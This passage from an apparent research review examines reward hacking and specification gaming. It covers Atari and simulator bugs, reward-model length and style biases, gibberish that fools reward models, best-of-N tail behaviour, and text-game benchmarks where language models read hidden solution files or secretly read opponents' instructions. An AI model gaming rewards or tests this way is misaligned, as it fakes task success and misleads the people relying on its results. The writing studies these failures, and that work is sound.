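The network with the highest average had found a bug. The network completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. For a reason the researchers couldn't identify, the game doesn't advance. The platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, put the previous record at around 24,000 points and add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

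The trick often failed. The same network scored low in 22 of the 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moves. The average and standard deviation that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report fit eight games of roughly 975,000 points and 22 of a few thousand. If so, the eight games supplied about 98 per cent of all the points, but no one game supplied more than about an eighth. The network that exploited the bug accounts for 92 per cent of the three networks' summed average scores, so one bug dominates the total.

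The size of the jump depends partly on the researchers' choice to stop every game after 25,000 steps. Lehman and colleagues report that the points could apparently have kept accumulating indefinitely. With half as many steps, the same bug would have earned far less. As in the boat race, the score is a large sum of repeated gains.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second Q*bert strategy, a slower loop. The agent waits until an enemy is beside it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for another life, so it can repeat this.

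Whether these exploits are errors depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms may only want to know which algorithm gets the most points, in which case a loophole doesn't matter. The million points in Q*bert are an error only if the score is supposed to measure how well the agent plays the game as people understand it.

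### Bugs in simulated physics

Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and alters the designs that score best. Two of the simulator bugs they describe produce nearly opposite patterns of events.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The software was applying a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. Because of this one error, the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot and gave a perfect score.

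Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that moved them forward in short time steps. It used the Euler method, which treats the speed at the start of each step as if it lasted for the whole step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements and larger for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which accumulated these errors into free energy and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Each step added only a little, so the error was spread across many time steps even though all of it came from one flaw in the simulator.

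Fixing one flaw sometimes revealed another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. The new creatures were heavy blocks on top of a long pole, and they tipped over head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some scored nearly ten times better than before.

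William Punch had a similar experience when he searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next result broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

These sequences complicate the claim that one exploit dominates, because an environment with many flaws can still produce runs that each show only one. A search that keeps only the highest scorers tends to settle on the highest-scoring loophole it has found, and lower-scoring loopholes stay hidden until someone fixes that one.

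### Sudden falls in true performance

If one exploit causes most of the error, true performance might drop suddenly once agents become capable enough to use it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately. Their main test varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

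| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic policy | Gives health costs too little weight | No |
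| Pandemic policy | Ignores political costs | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of total cost | Yes, gradually |

The speed proxy gives an example of an abrupt fall. Cars join a motorway from a side road, and the agent controls some of them. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks switch strategy and stop their cars before the merge, so the motorway traffic never has to slow down. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join, and merging makes all 20 travel at 25 metres a second. If the waiting car stops instead and the other 19 travel at 30, average speed rises to 28.5, but the average journey time rises sharply because one car never arrives.

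Insulin dosing had the only gradual fall. Larger networks gave the simulated patient more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. With insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, Pan and colleagues found that the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. The agent chooses a dose every five minutes, so the extra cost builds up over many small decisions, but those decisions all follow from leaving cost out of the reward.

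Whether true reward falls abruptly or gradually is therefore only weak evidence of whether one exploit dominates. Pan and colleagues didn't divide the lost reward among causes. They also trained a separate agent for each network size, so what looks like a jump could be a steep but continuous change between the sizes they tried. The result also depends on which variable the experiment changes. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, true reward didn't fall as networks grew, but it eventually fell when an agent trained for longer.

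Average results can also hide exploits. The Riverraid proxy that rewarded survival mostly worked, because agents that survived longer also passed more checkpoints and so earned more game points. But some agents used a simulator bug to keep the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

More recent work with language models hasn't shown one typical pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted known biases in the reward and tracked when models began to exploit them. The models did so gradually, and the timing varied greatly between biases. *SimHack* (2026) warns that a model which rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit during training and then use it at a rapidly increasing rate. The model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026)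 showed both gradual and rapid change. Its true pass rate peaked at 49 per cent around training step 100, but sustained hacking began only around step 164. In between, it increasingly produced honest solutions that satisfied the flawed checker but only part of the real task. Its true pass rate eventually fell to 12 per cent.

Pan and colleagues also found that more capable agents often earned less true reward. The pattern is less clear in language models. Rogero reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed results on whether they hack more often.

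### What the catalogue leaves out

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and other researchers' submissions. Roughly nine in ten of the 62 entries in an archived copy of their spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describe a single trick. One exception is a game of hide-and-seek in which agents found four ways to exploit the physics, such as standing on a box and "surfing" it across the play area. Another describes a general weakness of planning programs, which tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the world they model worst.

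At least nine entries in the catalogue describe loops that collect rewards repeatedly. A football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it, and a pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the same switch. The catalogue therefore supports the idea that a reward hack is usually one exploit much better than the idea that it is usually one large reward. Its entries rarely include scores with and without the trick, so we can't use them to calculate what share of an error each exploit caused.

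Like other such collections, this one can become biased towards single exploits at several stages. Anyone can submit an example through a form, but they must first notice it and think it worth sharing. Krakovna then checks that it is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. A simulator error that made every robot 2 per cent too fast would probably not pass any of these stages, even if it distorted thousands of results.

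Fourteen of the 62 entries went through two rounds of selection, because they come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits". They explain that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so most cases are never published. This leaves out exploits as well as small errors, though a slight bias may not even become an anecdote.

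Selective reporting could make dominant exploits look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 projects have a serious scoring error, and one exploit is the main cause in only 100 of them. If researchers report half of those 100 cases but only 1 per cent of the other 900, the catalogue will contain 50 cases with a dominant exploit and nine without. About 85 per cent of the catalogued cases would then have a dominant exploit, compared with 10 per cent of all the projects. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the catalogue can show that dominant exploits exist and take many forms, but not that they are usual.

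### Planted exploits in text games

A better sample would also count the games in which an agent doesn't hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, do this by planting exploits in text-based games and automatically recording whether a language model uses them. The model can play normally or look through a simulated file system. In single-player games, the file system may contain the solution, or source code with a useful bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug completes any shorter guess with letters from the secret word.

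Roth and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) at five levels of difficulty. They made the puzzles harder by reducing the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, increasing the Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and scrambling a sliding-tile puzzle with five to 50 random moves. Each model played ten games of each puzzle at each level. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. One likely reason is that honest play is less likely to win at a harder puzzle, so the exploit offers a bigger advantage.

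Making the exploit harder to find reduced hacking. In a separate Wordle test, the researchers varied how well they hid the solution file. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the instructions gave its location, and never when they had to find it themselves. Hack rates for the other three models also fell as the file became harder to reach. So a model's hack rate partly measures how easily it can find the loophole, as well as how willing it is to use it.

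Hacking also tended to recur within a series. Three of the models played 20 series of ten Wordle games each, with memory of earlier games in the same series. They often played several games before first using the solution file, but after that they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but memory may be enough to explain the pattern, because once a model has found the file, its location is in memory for later games. Differences between series could also contribute. If a model hacked in every game of half its series and in no game of the rest, its overall hack rate would be 50 per cent and its rate after a previous hack would be 100 per cent, even if one hack never made another more likely. Whatever the cause, a single discovery can account for most of the hacks in a series.

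The benchmark reduces the reporting bias, but it can't measure how common diffuse errors are, because its designers planted only distinct exploits. A recorded hack also doesn't always raise the score. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but some planted bugs made little difference. Some models may have opened a file out of curiosity, since the standard instructions for Wordle don't forbid it.

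In a wider comparison of 12 models, the most common exploit varied between models. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56 per cent of its series in games that had one, but never tampered with an opponent's instructions in two-player games. GLM-5.1 read the hidden solution in only 10 per cent, but secretly read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of the series where it could. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution, but used the planted bugs in 28 per cent. Closing the loophole that one model uses most could therefore leave another model's hacking almost unchanged.

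## Reward models trained on preferences: length, style and rare extreme errors

When someone finds a loophole in a game score, they can usually point to the rule behind it, because programmers wrote the rules. A reward model learns its rule from thousands of comparisons between answers, and nobody can read that rule directly, so researchers have to infer where its errors come from. They can compare its ratings with those of a better judge, change one feature of an answer at a time, or search for answers that it rates far too highly. The best-documented errors in ordinary training involve style, especially length, and raise the rating a little with every sentence. Searches have also found very large errors, but in text that a chat model would almost never write by itself.

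### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a chat model optimises harder against a reward model. They treated the ratings of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, because paying people to rate every answer would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it rated higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a chat model against each proxy.

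True reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy rating kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gain erodes later. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

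β shrank smoothly as the proxy model got larger. True reward peaked at almost the same d for chat models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger chat model didn't overoptimise sooner. Penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The gold model is a reward model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, so the experiment can't detect any bias the gold model shares with the proxies. If both score long answers too highly, the excess score counts as true reward.

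Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons in the training data, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could deliver. This reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold range.

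Aouad and colleagues derive this formula by treating optimisation as a choice among independent, normally distributed answers with incomplete information about which is best. In their account, the shortfall comes from the limited number of answers that the comparisons cover, not from a special exploit. But they assume from the start that true rewards are normally distributed, and for the smallest proxy a plain log M curve fits almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation against 99.2 per cent for their formula. The fit is compatible with light tails but is not a strong test of them.

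### Smooth curves can have a single cause

A smooth rise and fall suggests that error builds up gradually, which could come from many small biases or from a single feature. Suppose a reward model was trained only on answers of up to 100 words, among which longer ones were better, and learnt to add 3 points for every 100 words, but true quality peaks at 200 words.

| Length of answer | True quality | Rating | Error |
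|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 words | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 400 words | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As training makes answers longer, true quality rises and then falls without any sudden break, although length causes all of the error.

A rare exploit can also make average quality fall smoothly. In the earlier example with three possible answers, average quality fell gradually as more draws made the exploit more likely to appear. If the exploit is easier to find on some prompts than on others, the average over all prompts changes even more gradually. A curve of averages can't show that each answer either contains the exploit or doesn't.

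Gao and colleagues rule out independent normal noise as the explanation for the fall in true reward, because true reward would then keep rising with the proxy rating. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range the proxy learnt from. For example, in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### How much of the gain came from length

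Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured what share of the reward gain from training came with longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then grouped answers from before and after training by length and compared average ratings within each group.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are short before training, with an average reward model rating of 0.2, and 20 are long, with an average of 1.0. After training, 20 are short and average 0.25, and 80 are long and average 1.05. The overall average rises from 0.36 to 0.89, a gain of 0.53, but ratings rise by only 0.05 within each length group. About 9 per cent of the gain is therefore independent of length, and the rest comes from writing more long answers, which the reward model already rated higher.

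The table shows results for three training datasets. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process.

| Training data | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain not explained by length | How often the preferred answer in the data was the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: human ratings of answers to questions | 100 and 230 | 2% | 55.7% |
| RLCD: conversations with automatic labels | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63.1% |
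| Stack: upvotes on technical answers | 203 and 257 | 53% | 59.6% |

Length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but slightly less than half on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack answers had less room to grow because they started close to the maximum length. The WebGPT figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. In a second run, with a stronger penalty for drift, the share not explained by length rose to 15 per cent.

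The training data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied on length heavily. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would have matched the human choice 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet when the reward model rated eight answers to the same question, its ratings correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learnt. Most comparisons had little effect on the models, and the ones they learnt confidently tended to be ones where people had preferred the longer answer.

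The researchers then balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer had an advantage. This removed the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, because it had relied mostly on length. Balancing the Stack data worked much better. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and AI judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57 per cent of the time.

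Length can account for a large share of the gain without accounting for a large share of the error, because a longer answer can deserve a higher rating. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for normal training. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The judges may have a length bias of their own, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers took the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48 per cent of the time. These answers were longer than those trained with the length formula.

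Comparing groups of similar length also attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to accompany it, such as extra detail or more headings. The 98 per cent for WebGPT is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the effect of length alone. Even so, WebGPT is the clearest case of one feature dominating a reward model's behaviour. It is also a case of many small contributions, because no single word or sentence added much to the reward.

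### Several biases at once

To separate length from the features that accompany it, researchers have to change one feature while keeping the others fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite it again without that feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of the feature. For each feature, they tested 100 pairs of answers on four open reward models and asked three people to judge each pair.

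The strength of the reward models' preference for a feature was a poor guide to how often they disagreed with people. Their strongest preference was for lists, and they chose the answer with a list 89.5 per cent of the time. People liked lists about as much, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about one pair in eight. The models' preference for length was much weaker, at 60.1 per cent. They disagreed with the majority most often over jargon and vagueness, on more than half the pairs. The average disagreement across the five features was 39.4 per cent.

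The reward models again exaggerated patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who labelled the training data chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Correcting any single feature would not have removed most of the disagreement. The disagreement rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, apparently because the models had not overrated those features and retraining made them underrate them.

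These errors are more diffuse than those in the WebGPT study, but the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately exaggerated each feature and counted how often the reward models chose wrongly. They didn't measure how many points each feature added, or which features training would amplify most. Five moderate biases in a reward model can still lead to one dominant habit in the chat model if one is much easier to exploit than the rest. Length is a good candidate, since a model can almost always write more.

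Wang and colleagues judge that exploiting surface features is the most common form of reward hacking, but they support this with an explanation rather than a count of cases. They argue that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning. That would explain why models learn to use them so readily in training, but not whether one feature or several will account for most of the gain.

### A GPT-5 judge and a formatting mistake

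Length bias also appears with much stronger judges. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on mathematics, coding, translation and conversation, using several alternative sources of reward. They report that training with GPT-5 scoring each answer produced answers 30 per cent longer than training that relied partly on fixed rules, such as checking a final number or running the code.

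The average lengths differ by even more. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 1,462 tokens per answer when trained with the GPT-5 judge, 48 per cent more than the 986 it averaged when trained with the paper's own system, which chooses a suitable rule or reward model for each question. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 43 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is closer to the difference between the judge-trained versions and the untrained models, which was 37 per cent for Qwen and 33 per cent for Llama.

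Some of the extra length was probably useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Qwen's score rose from 32 to 92 per cent after training with the GPT-5 judge. The benefit is harder to assess in conversation, because GPT-5 also graded the final test. The model trained with GPT-5 as judge received the highest grade, 78 out of 100, but the same preference for length could have raised that grade.

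Other reward models in the experiment had weaker or opposite effects. Two of them made Qwen's answers only 7 and 12 per cent longer than the untrained model's, and one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, made them about a fifth shorter. With Llama, only the GPT-5 judge made answers longer. So length is a common bias, but an investigator can't assume it is the main one without testing the particular reward model.

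In the same study, a single formatting error made every answer on one benchmark count as wrong. Training against three different reward models took Qwen's score on GSM8K from 32 per cent to zero. The instructions asked for the final answer after a row of hash marks, but the reward models did not account for this, and the trained models learnt to put the answer in a box, the format that a second set of mathematics problems required. Their scores on that second set rose from 20 per cent to between 36 and 73 per cent, so they could still do arithmetic.

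### The tails of reward-model ratings

Stylistic biases mostly add to a rating in small steps. A reward model might also make rare, extreme errors, which are the ones that matter for the single-big-jump principle. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling.

Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences, each made of 1,024 random tokens. The ratings from the Pythia model looked roughly normal. Those from Starling were harder to interpret, with a slight lean towards high values and one outlier. The Hill estimate settled near 0.2 at the highest values but fluctuated at lower ones. An estimate of 0.2 would mean a tail index of about 5 if the tail followed a power law. They call this result ambiguous.

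Random tokens don't represent a chat model's writing well, so the researchers also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 passages of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling. The scores were close to normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side than the high side. For a power law, the Hill estimate should settle at a stable value, but here it never did.

A sample of this size can't rule out very rare exploits. If a trick never appears in 16,000 passages, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one passage in 5,300. Best-of-N with 60,000 draws, as in Gao and colleagues' largest test, would regularly find tricks several times rarer than that.

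Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for highly rated strings, using a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the rating. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's normal output, but Llama would write that string with a probability of only about e^(−1340).

A model that is penalised for KL divergence gains almost nothing from such a string. If the model used it for 1 per cent of its answers, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average rating would rise by only about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Best-of-N with about 1.7 million draws has the same divergence and would raise the rating far more.

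### Why true reward fell despite light tails

Gao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems imply that optimisation should keep improving true performance if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true performance. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that the error is light-tailed, yet true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' earlier experiment.

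They think the independence assumption is the one that fails. Optimising for high error may bring out features that people dislike, so the answers with the largest errors also tend to be worse. Length has this effect in the invented table above, where each extra sentence beyond 200 words raises the rating but lowers the quality, so the error grows as quality falls. True performance then falls even without extreme values.

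They also say that better search methods might reveal heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the error in OpenAI's models might have been heavy-tailed all along. Neither study can exclude these possibilities, because the two studies examined different models and Gao and colleagues didn't publish the distribution of errors. Dependence is the simplest of the three explanations, because it requires no undiscovered extreme errors and Gao and colleagues had already observed over-long answers.

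If that explanation is right, we can infer little from a fall in true reward about how many causes it had. The fall could come from a single feature that people come to dislike when there is too much of it, or from ten such features.

### Nonsense that earns a high rating

Later work did find extreme errors in a much stronger reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that a reward model would rate highly. The search needed only the reward model's ratings, and the researchers switched off the penalty for drift.

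The attack's main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average rating of 17.48. The most successful version of the attack produced repeated fragments of code and of text in several languages, which averaged 43.78. Practically all of that rating was error, because the responses didn't answer the prompts. All 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

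Nonsense in general doesn't earn high ratings. Random tokens averaged −3.42, and none outscored GPT-5. The attack also worked on a second reward model, where two versions averaged 16.86 and 14.81, against GPT-5's 8.12.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rating built up gradually over a response. In one version of the attack, they cut the text off at different points and scored what was left. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average rating got no higher than about 7, well below GPT-5's, but at the full 2,048 tokens it jumped to more than 30. The last eighth of the text was decisive, but it may have worked only because of the text before it, so dividing the rating among the tokens would be arbitrary. With a length bias, by contrast, each extra sentence adds a similar amount.

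### Errors that exist and errors that training reaches

An extreme error in the reward model affects a chat model only if optimisation can find it. Best-of-N selects only from samples the chat model writes. It would need around 10^582 samples to have a reasonable chance of drawing Kwa and colleagues' highest-scoring string, so in practice it won't find that error.

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards outputs that were originally very unlikely, but a penalty for drift discourages this. Singhal and colleagues subtracted 0.04 times the KL divergence from the reward. With that penalty, always writing Kwa and colleagues' string, which had an original probability of e^(−1340), would lower the reward by about 54 points. The nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found scored only 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. The comparison is only a rough guide because these numbers come from different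 models with different rating scales. But the highly rated nonsense was up to 15 times as long as Kwa and colleagues' string, and a normal chat model would probably be even less likely to write it.

The starting point also matters, because a reinforcement learning algorithm can strengthen only the outputs it tries. Zhang and colleagues' search began with text that was already scrambled, and about 1 per cent of its first attempts beat GPT-5, so the algorithm had successful outputs to strengthen. A normal chat model starts with readable answers. To reach the same nonsense, it would probably have to pass through garbled text that the reward model rates badly, and training would push it back.

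Feng and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because one of their reward models was the same Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues fooled. Training against it lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 61 to 11 per cent and its conversation grade from 69 to 60 out of 100. Qwen's conversation grade barely changed, from 72 to 71. Neither model can have been writing mostly nonsense, since GPT-5 would hardly have graded nonsense that highly. However, the run with the GPT-5 judge lasted only 80 steps, and if the others were as short, they are weak evidence of what longer training would do.

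Removing the penalty, training for longer or starting from stranger text could each make it possible for a model to find extreme errors in the reward model. Some exploits don't require any of these changes because they are both highly rated and easy to write, such as the short fixed strings that fool some AI judges.

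## Best-of-N selection: what the top of the score distribution shows

Best-of-N selection is a cleaner test of extreme errors than training, because the chat model never changes. Researchers can generate a pool of answers once, rate and check each one, and calculate what users would receive at any N up to the size of the pool. As N grows, the result depends more on the highest ratings. At N = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1 per cent of ratings 47 per cent of the time, since the chance that all 64 answers fall below that level is 0.99^64, or 53 per cent.

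The selected answer is also likely to be overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Some error in the ratings is enough to cause this, and that error could come from one exploit or from many small biases.

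### How a small defect can decide the result

Gui and colleagues express the result of best-of-N as a single integral, using a set-up from Khalaf and colleagues. They replace each rating with its quantile u, the share of possible answers to the same prompt with a lower rating. Q(u) is the average true performance of answers at quantile u.

- An answer at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1).
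- Any of the N answers could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1).
- Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true performance of the selected answer:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

At N = 1, this is the plain average of Q. Only the order of the ratings matters, so stretching or squeezing the rating scale doesn't change the result.

In an invented example, the chance that an answer is correct rises steadily with a reward model's rating, from 40 per cent at the lowest rating to 80 per cent at the highest. A second reward model is identical except that only 20 per cent of the answers it rates in the top 1 per cent are correct.

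| N | Correct with the first reward model | Correct with the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 8 | 75.6% | 70.9% |
| 64 | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| 512 | 79.9% | 20.3% |

The defect lowers the average over all answers by only 0.6 points, but it lowers the best-of-N result by 28 points at N = 64. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ of ratings starts to matter when N is around 1/δ. A test at small N therefore can't rule out a fall at larger N, even if performance has risen steadily up to that point.

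An extra answer changes the result only if it outranks the best answer so far. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak. But true performance can change direction more than once, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are correct in the bottom half of the ratings, 80 per cent between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20 per cent from there to the 99.9th, and all of them above that. The selected answer is then correct 44 per cent of the time at N = 1, 56 per cent at N = 3, 25 per cent at N = 30 and 96 per cent at N = 3,000. So a developer who sees performance start to fall can't be sure it will keep falling.

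### Three kinds of error

The shape of Q near the top depends on the tail of the error. Gui and colleagues assume that true performance has a maximum and is independent of the error. In the simplest case, half the answers are correct, and the rating is a random error plus 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. A rating of s then comes from a correct answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. The odds that the answer is correct equal the ratio of the error's density at s − 1 to its density at s.

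- For normal error with standard deviation 1, the odds are e^(s − 1/2). They are 12 to 1 at a rating of 3 and 90 to 1 at a rating of 5, so larger N keeps improving the result.
- Laplace error has a density that falls exponentially on both sides of zero. With a scale of 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at every rating above 1, so the share of correct answers levels off at 73 per cent.
- For error with a tail probability of 1/x², the odds are (s/(s − 1))³. They are 3.4 to 1 at a rating of 3 but only 1.03 to 1 at a rating of 100, so the share of correct answers returns to about half.

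The normal and heavy-tailed cases agree with the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, and the Laplace case fills the gap between them.

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with N up to 512. With the heaviest tails, true performance always rose and then fell. A stronger correlation between rating and truth only delayed the peak, which moved from N = 12 to N = 32 for the heaviest tail they tried as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.95. When the error was technically heavy-tailed but close to normal, performance was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

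Heavy tails also affect the ratings themselves less under best-of-N than under training with a KL penalty. In their work on Rényi divergence, Zhang and colleagues show that if ratings have a tail like e^(−x^θ), the average winning rating grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). Best-of-N therefore can't produce the enormous rating gains with almost no divergence that Kwa and colleagues' first theorem allows. The bound covers only the rating, so the selected answers could still be poor.

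### When wrong answers have more variable ratings

Normally distributed error is safe only if its variance is the same for good and bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if the variance is largest at one level of true performance, extremely high ratings come almost entirely from answers at that level. If that level is low, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random once N is large enough, as happened in some of their simulations. In one setting where performance fell at large N, the ratings still put the better of two answers first 83 per cent of the time.

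Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the simpler case in which every answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-rated correct answer beats the highest-rated wrong one. Let the ratings of correct answers be normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n normal values is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the two highest ratings are about equal when

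μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If correct answers have a higher mean score but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, the top-scoring answer tends to be correct when there are few samples and wrong beyond about n* samples. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. The formula for n* is only a rough guide, because it ignores how many of the answers are correct and doesn't give the exact N at which accuracy peaks.

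Yano and colleagues tested the idea on 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pairing. Six reward models rated the answers. In 71 per cent of cases, the ratings of wrong answers were lower on average and more variable than those of correct answers.

Accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall in 71 per cent of cases at a practical N. For a reward model called RAMO on school mathematics, the published average scores are −2.8 for correct answers and −4.0 for wrong ones, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.2. By the formula, the crossover comes at around 20 samples. For one of the Skywork reward models on harder mathematics, the average scores are 6.4 apart and the standard deviations are about 6.5 and 6.9, so the crossover would take far more samples than anyone could draw.

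Averages can hide both patterns. With another Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33 per cent at N = 32 to 39 per cent at N = 8,192, but it fell from 16 to 5 per cent on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing reward hacking.

### Failures in code generation

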